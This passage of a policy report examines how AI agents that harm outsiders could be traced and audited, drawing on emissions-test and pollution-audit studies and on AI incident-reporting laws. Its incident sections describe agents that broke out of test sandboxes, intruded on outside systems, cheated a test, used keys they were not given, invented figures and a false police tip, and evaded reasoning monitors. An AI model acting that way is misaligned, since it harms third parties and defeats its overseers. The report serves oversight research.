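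The time a search takes depends on how many sessions were active in the window, because the developer can ignore the rest of its logs. The researchers timed exact-text searches on between 2,000 and 13,000 sessions. The time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and searching stored tokens was about twice as fast as searching characters. At that rate, searching a million sessions would take about 77 times as long as the largest test, though a developer could split the work among many machines. Searching by meaning would probably take more computation, because a classifier has to assess every session.

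### What a search depends on

The protocol can trace an agent only if its model runs on a company's servers. Rathbun ran on a machine its owner controlled, but it could still be traced as long as its model ran elsewhere. Someone who runs an open model entirely on their own hardware leaves no log with anyone. If a company hosts the open model, the agent can be traced, because the company keeps account records just as OpenAI or Anthropic does.

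Victims cannot start a search themselves. The researchers limit requests to authorized bodies to prevent misuse, such as a company trying to find out which journalist's agent has been reading its website. In the matplotlib case, Shambaugh would probably have had to persuade GitHub's abuse team to act for him. A restaurant owner who gets an unwanted call from an agent has no such platform to turn to, and police are unlikely to open a case over one call.

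The developer also has to be willing to help. The researchers assume that it keeps logs for a while, searches honestly and doesn't tip off the owner. Without a legal duty or an industry agreement, a developer has a commercial reason to be slow, because it pays for the search and may lose a customer as a result. Repeated complaints about the same account might change that, since an agent that attacks people can also damage the developer's reputation.

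Each search also raises a privacy problem, because it scans the sessions of customers who have done nothing wrong. The protocol keeps their content inside the developer's systems, and the body that requested the search does not see it. A false match could still get an innocent customer warned or suspended. Chocron and colleagues want developers to record every request, have staff or lawyers review matches before anyone acts, and require stronger matches where a mistake would be more serious. A developer could reasonably send a warning email on weaker evidence than it would need to give a customer's name to the police.

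### Agents that identify themselves in advance

Tracing would be easier if agents carried identification from the start. Shambaugh wants rules that require AI systems to identify themselves, make their owners traceable and liable, and oblige platforms to enforce these requirements. Agents could identify themselves with cryptographically signed web requests, which Srinivasan recommends, or with an agent ID, a registered identifier for one agent. A registry can link the ID to the person responsible, much as a license plate links a car to its owner.

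| Method | Whom it can identify | What has to happen beforehand | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed request | Whoever holds the signing key, often the developer | The sender signs each request | Before a site lets the agent in |
| Agent ID | The owner, through the registry | The owner registers the agent | Before or after an incident |
| Marker search | The account that used the model | The developer keeps logs | After an incident, if the agent has read a marker |

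Only some agents identify themselves to websites. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, but Instinct and Muse do not identify themselves. A site that admitted only signed agents would turn away many agents that people already use.

Signatures suit agents whose developer also sends the web requests, as when a company runs the browser on its own servers. Rathbun's requests to GitHub came from the owner's machine, so the companies whose models it used had no requests to sign. An agent ID could have covered this case, but anyone can run OpenClaw, which is free software, without registering. The owner would have needed a reason to register, such as a GitHub rule that agents without an ID may not propose code. A marker search could have worked without such a rule or the owner's help if one of the model companies had answered the search request.

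Registration also burdens every owner in order to deal with the few whose agents do harm. Depending on the design, it may reveal to each site who is behind a visit, or give one registry a record of what many people's agents do. The main advantage of a marker search over universal registration is that it affects nobody until somebody reports harm. Its main disadvantage is delay. A registered ID would already be on record, but an agent may have finished its work and gone before an authorized body can put a marker in front of it.

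Either method could give an owner a reason to supervise an agent. If an owner faces a $2,000 claim and a 1 percent chance that anyone will trace the agent, the expected loss is $20, which is hardly enough to justify spending an evening reading its drafts. At a 50 percent chance, the expected loss is $1,000. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether owners are traced through a registry or a log search, as long as they believe they will be.

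Identification has a disadvantage for the agent too. Rathbun's website identified it as an AI, and Shambaugh rejected the proposal partly for that reason. An owner who wants code accepted may decide that the next agent should pass as a person, just as Amazon's blocks give developers of shopping agents a reason not to label them. But the label helped Shambaugh, who says that because he knew an agent had written the article, he did not have to worry that it came from an obsessive person who might hurt him.

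## Laboratory agents that intruded on outside systems

In three incidents in 2026, agents under test interfered with other organizations' systems, and their developers took between eight days and ten weeks to notice. These delays occurred even though customer review should work better in a laboratory than anywhere else. The developer there is also the customer, because it sets the task and receives the result, and it keeps a transcript of the agent's actions and, often, its reasoning. Rathbun's owner, by contrast, followed the agent mainly through its blog.

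| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Date of the act | From July 11 | June 19 | July 18 |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI, by August 12 | Anthropic, on September 28 |
| When the developer told the victim | July 20 or 21 | September 10 | October 7 |
| Days from the act to that notice | About 10 | 83 | 81 |

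### An intruder that Hugging Face could not name

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its detection software, which uses a language model to pick out real alarms, flagged a break-in that had spread through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. The company shut the intruder out, reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on July 16. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but did not know which model the agent used or who was running it.

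Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company had to use an open model on its own machines instead.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to have no internet access. They found a way online through OpenAI's own systems, left messages for each other and looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face. Most had already got the right answers by cheating, so the attack did not raise their scores, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answers.

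OpenAI gained nothing from the intrusion, and the cheating undermined a test whose results it wanted. It therefore had reason to object under the flagging rule, but its monitoring system was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was, so the warning did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

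Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI (2026) said its security team discovered the activity, and its later timeline dates the first alert to July 19 and the link to Hugging Face to July 20. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) says OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face informed it weeks later. A delay of weeks is hard to reconcile with the published dates, since OpenAI announced its role only ten days after the break-in began. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (iTnews) cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI noticed well after Hugging Face had contained the threat, which fits OpenAI's dates. All of these accounts agree that Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did.

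OpenAI then took the main model involved out of use, delayed some training and began monitoring all tests in which its strongest models use tools. It also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services during the attack, and said it was notifying the services' owners.

### A breach that Australia learned about by email

In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The portal held aggregate statistics, not patients' medical histories.

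*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met blocks telling it "no" and found a way around them. Nobody in the government noticed, and Albanese said the investigation would also examine why.

An ordinary customer who asked the same question would probably not have noticed either. The more complete the health spending figures they received, the less reason they would have had to ask where the figures came from.

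OpenAI found the breach while reviewing what it described as billions of test and training runs. It had recorded the incident internally by August 12, 54 days after the breach, but took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a mistaken warning would have wasted the government's time, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning while it checked. During the delay, others may still have been able to exploit the flaw in the portal.

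OpenAI emailed its warning to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Australia has since set up a taskforce, which is considering whether anyone committed a crime. The breach has also strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

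### A false murder tip marked as spam

Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the agent reached a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

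The agent's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. That matters for judging the model, but the police received a false statement regardless of its intent.

The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that the department also requires a person to review every tip, so the false one would have faced another check. These safeguards protected the investigation, but they did not reveal that a company's AI agent was inventing evidence. Anderson's (2026) *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* reports that the police learned this only when Anthropic told them, and then found the tip in their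 records.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and met them the next day. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. It shut down the test and later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The city is exploring new regulations, and the White House said AI companies must now notify those affected by such incidents, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

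Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face, which knew it had been attacked but not by whom. It would not have helped Services Australia or the Philadelphia police, who did not know there was anything to trace. Scale and expertise probably explain much of the difference. Hugging Face is a technology company that faced thousands of hostile actions, whereas the police received one anonymous form among others they discard.

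### What Anthropic found when it searched

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review started on July 23, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

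In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
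- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- A research model broke into a company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organizations. Neither had noticed the intrusion, although one of the victims was a security company. Two organizations are too few to estimate how often victims miss an intrusion, but they show that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an agent has done no harm.

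Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Spot checks would probably have missed them. Before these incidents, Anthropic mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of its test transcripts after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A random 1 percent sample would have had about a 6 percent chance of including even one of the six.

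The first search also missed a set of tests that had internet access, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked them. Anthropic found these tests in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

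Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The sources it lists include security testing, other evaluations, training and the logs of agents working under other agents, but it does not mention customers' sessions. A first pass selected the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were at least as serious.

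That result does not rule out milder misconduct, and Anthropic soon reported some. On October 9 it published the Philadelphia case and others in which Claude exploited a flaw in a university's server, submitted a real government form and obtained paid public data for free. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that these cases came from the transcript review that began in July. A search designed to find break-ins could easily rank a false tip too low to report.

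A reviewer that trusts an agent's stated reasons can also miss serious cases. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward and found that they would have missed the malicious package. Mythos 5 had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted that reasoning. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior.

Anthropic initially gave its models' reasoning too much weight. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had said they were in a simulation. After a closer study, it withdrew that view and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. The evidence had indicated that the models were on the real internet, and they had interpreted it in ways that let them continue. Outsiders with only the first report could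 have done little to correct it, which is a reason to let evaluators such as METR see the transcripts.

### Searching customers' sessions for harm to others

A similar search of customers' sessions could find harm without relying on reports from the customers who benefited from it. When an agent tells a supplier that a rival has offered a lower price, the transcript may show that the agent never received such an offer. The developer could also count the pages an agent opened to answer one question, or the times it refreshed a restaurant's booking page.

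Some harm depends on facts that the transcript doesn't contain. An agent's call to a restaurant looks innocent unless the reader knows that the owner told an earlier agent to stop. If a hundred agents each make a modest number of requests to the same small website, every transcript looks harmless. The developer would have to combine the transcripts to see the overload, and even then it would see only its own agents' requests.

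Such a search is also expensive. If each second-stage review cost a hypothetical 10 cents, reviewing 9.2 million transcripts would cost $920,000, or $230,000 for each of the four incidents. The full cost would be higher, because the seven runs behind the incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report an incident start only once a company knows about it. A developer that searches less therefore saves money and has less to report.

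Privacy is another obstacle, as it is with a marker search. Customers who benefit from an agent's misconduct also have a less legitimate reason to object to a search.

### Who discovered OpenAI's published cases

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents. It appears to have discovered at least eight of them itself.

| Cases | Number | Who discovered them |
|---|---|---|
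| Published on September 16 | 6 | OpenAI, during training or evaluation |
| Published by October 16 and rated "critical" | 2 | OpenAI, months after the acts |
| All others | 11 | Not established |

The first row is based on OpenAI's statement in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. The second is based on *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), which reports that the latest four cases involved financial, medical and government data.

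None of the six September cases is credited to a paying customer. We can infer little from this about how often customers complain, because the cases arose in training and evaluation, which have no outside customers. Only OpenAI and the affected third parties could have noticed them.

According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had publicly reported them, including an intrusion involving the software package service RubyGems. Reuters also revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI already knew about the takeover but had decided not to disclose it because it did not consider it a security incident.

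The wiki shows why counting who discovered each case can make a developer look better than it should. If OpenAI finds ten incidents and publishes only the five it considers important, it will appear to catch its own mistakes, while the owners of the other five sites may never learn what happened. OpenAI has said that its September reports did not cover all known cases and do not indicate how common such behavior is.

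### Tests without the usual safeguards

A developer could object that these incidents are weak evidence about the agents customers pay for. Laboratories often test models with some protections switched off to measure what the models can do. Security tests also reward persistence and involve attacking something, which few customers ask an agent to do. Anthropic considers the behavior in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use.

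After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the systems around it during security exercises. Adding ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the company's three main incidents, and that the separate safeguard in its coding product would have blocked two.

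These results are a good reason not to use the laboratory incidents to predict how often customers' agents break into companies. The risk still isn't negligible, because customers use agents so much. Suppose an agent without safeguards intrudes on an outside system in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and safeguards reduce that rate 100-fold. If customers gave agents 10 million tasks a day, there would still be 100 intrusions daily. The 1-in-1,000 rate is invented and may be far too high for everyday tasks.

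The protection also depends on how a customer runs the model. OpenAI measured its 100-fold reduction with ChatGPT's own software, but many customers connect a model to other programs. Rathbun's owner, for example, used OpenClaw and a combative personality file. Nobody has shown that the reduction would be as large in a setup like that.

The objection is weaker for the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents. The Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards, but OpenAI had asked it to look up health spending, not to attack anything. The false tip in the Philadelphia incident required no hacking, so a filter trained to recognize cyberattacks would probably not have stopped the agent from typing two untrue sentences into a public form.

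One of OpenAI's September cases likewise began with a routine question, about earnings in a California county. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the model found an exposed API key, a code that gives software access to a service, and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. A customer who checked the answer might have noticed that the figures were invented. If the key had produced real figures, the customer would have had a correct answer and no reason to ask whose key the model had used.

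The case closest to paid work came from an Anthropic researcher's ordinary use of Mythos 5. According to Search Engine Journal, the model found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token, a temporary pass to its data, and used one to query a database that normally requires a fee. Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general models, so the case is imperfect evidence about most customers' agents. But the incentives were the same as in a commercial setting, because the researcher got the data without paying and the agency lost the fee.

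## Emissions tests and factory audits paid for by the party being checked

A developer that searches its customers' sessions for harm to others may find misconduct that those customers would rather it ignored. If they can switch to a less careful developer, it loses sales on top of what it spends on the search. Inspectors in other trades have long faced the same pressure, and two large studies measured how it affects their honesty.

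### Garages that compete for drivers

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. The driver picks the garage and wants the car to pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined about 28 million tests that 11,423 garages ran between 2007 and 2010.

The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and repairs are worth far more to a garage than tests. About 42 percent of drivers return, and if each returning driver brought in $1,100 a year in gross profit on repairs, failing a car would cost the garage an average of about $50 in the following year, nearly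 twice the higher test fee. The true figure is probably lower, because some drivers have their repairs done elsewhere.

The test reads the car's onboard computer, which stores a code when it detects a fault that may raise emissions. A mechanic can erase the codes, for instance by disconnecting the battery. This also resets several readiness indicators, which show whether the computer has rechecked the car. If enough indicators show ready before the computer detects the fault again, the car passes. A mechanic can also connect the testing equipment to a clean car of the same make and model instead.

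### Signs that rivals made garages lenient

Because Bennett and colleagues could not see which passes were false, they compared pass rates at garages with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. They adjusted for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the neighborhood. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93 percent. That is one extra pass for roughly every 80 cars that would otherwise fail.

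Busy neighborhoods may differ in ways these adjustments miss, so the researchers also checked whether the effect was stronger where cheating was easier or more rewarding.

| Tests compared | Change in pass rate for each additional nearby garage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |
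| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | No clear change |

The best evidence of cheating comes from comparing older and newer cars. Cars up to model year 2000 may pass with two readiness indicators unset, but newer cars may have only one, so erasing codes works better on older cars. If the reason were that drivers in busy areas took better care of their cars, newer cars there should have passed more often too, but they did not. Newer cars fail less often, so they have less room to improve, but that would only shrink the effect.

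New garages had the most to gain from leniency, because they had few regular customers and about three quarters of them closed within two years. When no rival was nearby, their pass rate was about one percentage point lower than that of established garages, but each additional competitor raised it about four times as much as it raised the established garages' rate. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, so a garage had less to gain by passing their cars.

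Fleet garages test only their own organization's vehicles, so they have no drivers to lose to competitors. They did not become more lenient when other garages were close by, but their pass rate fell by about 0.8 points for each nearby garage. Competition for drivers cannot explain that fall, so location must also affect pass rates in some other way, which makes the comparison with fleet garages less convincing. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively show that competition caused the leniency.

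They estimate that competition within 0.2 miles led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years, which is only about 2 percent of the number of failed tests. Earlier studies they cite, from California, New York and Mexico, estimated that 20 to 50 percent of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. Much of the leniency may therefore occur at garages with no rival that close, since drivers can travel farther. The researchers compare the extra pollution to that of a million more cars, assuming that each wrongly passed car pollutes 20 times as much as the average car. Even if that assumption were right, the figure would be 780,000.

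A Swedish study, *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022), addresses the doubt about causation more directly. Habte and Holm analyzed 22.5 million roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015 using instrumental variables, a method that relies on changes in competition that have no other link to whether cars pass. Stations in highly competitive markets were more lenient, even though Sweden had designed its market to discourage leniency.

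### Factories that hired their own auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has required independent pollution audits of certain factories since 1996. Under the usual arrangement, the factory chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution control board. The board could decertify dishonest auditors and close factories that broke the rules.

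Few people trusted the audit reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives the average price factories reported paying for an audit as 24,000 rupees, or about $480. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors presumably made up readings instead of taking them.

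The researchers worked with the board on an experiment covering all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half for a new arrangement with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
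3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories that still chose their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93 percent of the factories met the limit for particles in the air, but 59 percent exceeded it in the repeat readings.

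| | Factory chose and paid | Random assignment and central payment |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to the repeats | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Better auditors cannot explain all of the drop, because some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year and reported more pollution at the factories they had not chosen.

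### Cleaner water from the worst polluters

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 percent. Almost all of it was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

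The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment tested all four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues explain why the parts probably need each other. Without repeat readings, auditors could collect the higher fee and still skip the work. If factories could still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would keep winning business even with repeat readings. Random assignment would achieve little if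 the fee were too low to cover the cost of taking measurements.

By a tentative estimate, the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. The experiment lasted only two years, and the people repeating the readings might eventually start colluding with auditors.

### What India did next

Gujarat adopted much of the design. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment, the board approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL reports that software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditor nor an official can influence the choice. Factories pay a fixed fee for the audit. J-PAL gives no figures on whether audits across the state became as accurate as those in the experiment.

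India's national rules are less clear about who chooses the auditor. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's Environment Audit Rules (2025) require random assignment of auditors but also list audits that a project's developer may assign. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticizes them for letting an official's findings override an auditor's and for not requiring anyone to publish audit reports.

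The party being checked still pays the auditor in the market for carbon offsets, which companies buy to compensate for their emissions. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes a study by the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles of 95 projects already known to have significantly overstated their benefits. Of the active auditors approved by Verra, the largest offset registry, 64 percent had validated at least one of these projects. An auditor with many clients could get one wrong and the rest right, so this figure is not an error rate, but it suggests that removing a few bad auditors would not solve the problem. Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports that Coglianese and Giles blame unconscious bias as well as money, which means an auditor could favor a client without intending to.

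### When an agent's developer is like a garage

The comparison with garages fits best where a developer needs a customer's approval to keep their business. A customer whose agent refuses to bluff suppliers can try another developer's agent, just as a driver can try another garage. The customer doesn't have to ask for the bluff. Participants in the die-roll experiments didn't have to ask for a lie either when they set a profit goal. If a developer keeps whichever version of its agent customers rate highest, and bluffing earns higher ratings, it will end up selling an agent that bluffs, even without intending to.

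If agents follow the pattern in New York, competition should increase leniency toward third parties most among new developers and least where customers rarely switch. The effect may be weaker than it was for garages, because developers also compete on price, speed and skill. Garages had little to compete on except leniency because the state fixed their prices.

The comparison does not hold when the customer is the only reviewer. A garage or auditor has a legal duty to report honestly and can lose its license if it doesn't. In 2010, New York revoked 66 inspection licenses and suspended 109. A customer who accepts an order of toner has no duty to protect the supplier, so keeping quiet about a lie is not a false report. Changing who pays for the review would not help until someone appointed a reviewer to protect third parties.

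It also fails when the harm leaves no measurable trace. The Gujarat reform worked partly because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet days later. An invented quote is even easier to recheck, because the transcript does not change. But no single transcript shows an overload that many agents cause together, and an unrecorded phone call leaves nothing to check. Bargaining also has no standard comparable to a legal limit on particles. If two reviewers disagree about whether "we have other options" was a lie, a recheck can reveal their disagreement but not settle it.

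### Reading a random sample of agent records

If the Gujarat design were adapted for agents, an outside body would draw sessions at random from a developer's logs. It would assign each session to a reviewer whom neither the developer nor the customer had chosen, and pay the reviewer a flat fee from a fund that all developers contribute to. The reviewer would look for harm to third parties, such as invented quotes or attempts to get around a block. A second reviewer would reread one session in five.

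Suppose a developer's customers run 10 million agent sessions a month, and reviewers read 10,000 of them at $5 each. Including the rereading, the reviews would cost $60,000 a month, or 0.6 cents per session run. If agents lied to a counterparty in one session in 1,000, the sample would contain about ten lies, enough to estimate roughly how common they are. These figures are invented, and long sessions would cost more to read.

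Intrusions occurred in about one in 23,500 of Anthropic's test runs, and the same sample would have only about a one in three chance of including an act that rare. Random review is therefore better suited to common, minor misconduct than to rare break-ins. It also puts more pressure on the developer than on the customer. If a customer's agent lies once, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance that a reviewer reads that session, but the average conduct of the developer's agents would be reported every month.

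Privacy would probably be a bigger obstacle than money. An auditor can measure a factory's pollution at the chimney or the drain without reading the company's correspondence. But if an agent cites a rival's quote in a message to a supplier, a reviewer can't tell from the message alone whether the quote was real. The reviewer also has to see what the agent knew, which may include the customer's prices, plans and correspondence. At the sampling rate above, a business that ran 1,000 sessions a year would have a 63 percent chance of a stranger reading at least one.

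Removing names and letting reviewers work only on the developer's own systems would expose less confidential information. India's rules for factory auditors treat unauthorized disclosure as professional misconduct, and agent reviewers could work under a similar rule. But strict confidentiality can keep an injured party from learning what happened, so a scheme would need an exception for telling a supplier that an agent had cheated it.

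Some customers would avoid the scheme. About 30 percent of the factories in the Gujarat experiment filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty ones avoided being audited. An agent's owner can do the same by running an open model on private hardware.

The findings would also need to have consequences. In a later experiment in the Gujarati city of Surat, described by J-PAL, factories that already had continuous pollution monitors joined a market for pollution permits. They cut their emissions by 20 to 30 percent compared with factories that remained under the ordinary rules. Having a monitor was not enough to achieve that reduction, and a developer that already keeps complete logs may likewise change little until somebody penalizes it for the misbehavior recorded in them.

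### Proposals for independent AI auditors

Several papers propose parts of this design for audits of AI developers and their models. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites the Gujarat experiment as evidence that auditors are more accurate when they are paid from a common pool. This overstates the role of payment, since the experiment also changed three other things. The paper also warns about a "cooperative audit" of the hiring-software company Pymetrics, in which the company helped choose the questions the auditors would ask.

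*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes that outside auditors whom the developer did not select get early access to new models. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) would let the audited company choose its auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardized. Otherwise, a public body should do the audit or appoint the auditor. The paper allows private auditors to handle high-volume work that involves no sensitive information. Agent sessions are numerous but also sensitive, so this division doesn't clearly assign them to either private or public auditors.

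*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that payment not depend on an audit's results and that lead auditors have no direct financial stake in the company. It also suggests that when the client pays for an audit directly, publishing the audit's terms may improve quality. But a flat fee doesn't remove the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's audits if the client still chooses next year's auditor. The same question will arise in Illinois, which will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028.

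Before anyone built a full scheme, a developer could test the main idea cheaply by giving the same agent sessions to two groups of reviewers. The developer would choose and pay one group itself, while an outside body would assign the other at random and pay it from a separate fund. If the first group reported fewer cases of agents lying to suppliers, the gap would show how much the choice and payment of reviewers affected what they reported.

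## Which of these acts the law requires anyone to report

If the law required developers to report an agent's lie, the deceived supplier could find out without anyone sampling logs. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to report some AI incidents. Their laws don't cover most of the acts in the earlier cases, and the reports they require go to a government office rather than to the person harmed.

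### What counts as an incident in three American states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

All three states place the reporting duty on frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A startup that builds an agent on another company's model has no duty to report, and neither do the startup's customers.

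AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois use the same list:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
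3. A loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, committed a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

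Theft here includes theft by false pretense, so a lie that wins a $400 discount might count. But agents would have to tell it more than 2.5 million times to pass $1 billion, and all those lies would have to count as one incident. Price-fixing isn't on the list, so a cartel of agents that cost shoppers $2 billion would not qualify unless the agents had also evaded control or committed a listed crime.

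Deceiving the developer is the only item on the list that counts even if no one has been hurt. Lawmakers therefore treated a model's lie to its developer as a possible warning sign, but not its lie to a supplier. SB 53 was broader before amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### What an outsider can do under the state laws

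Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, anyone may report an incident to the state, but officials must review developers' reports and only "may review" the public's. The report has to explain why the incident qualifies, which is hard for an outsider. A supplier rarely knows which model an agent uses, and usually only the developer can discover that a model has deceived the developer.

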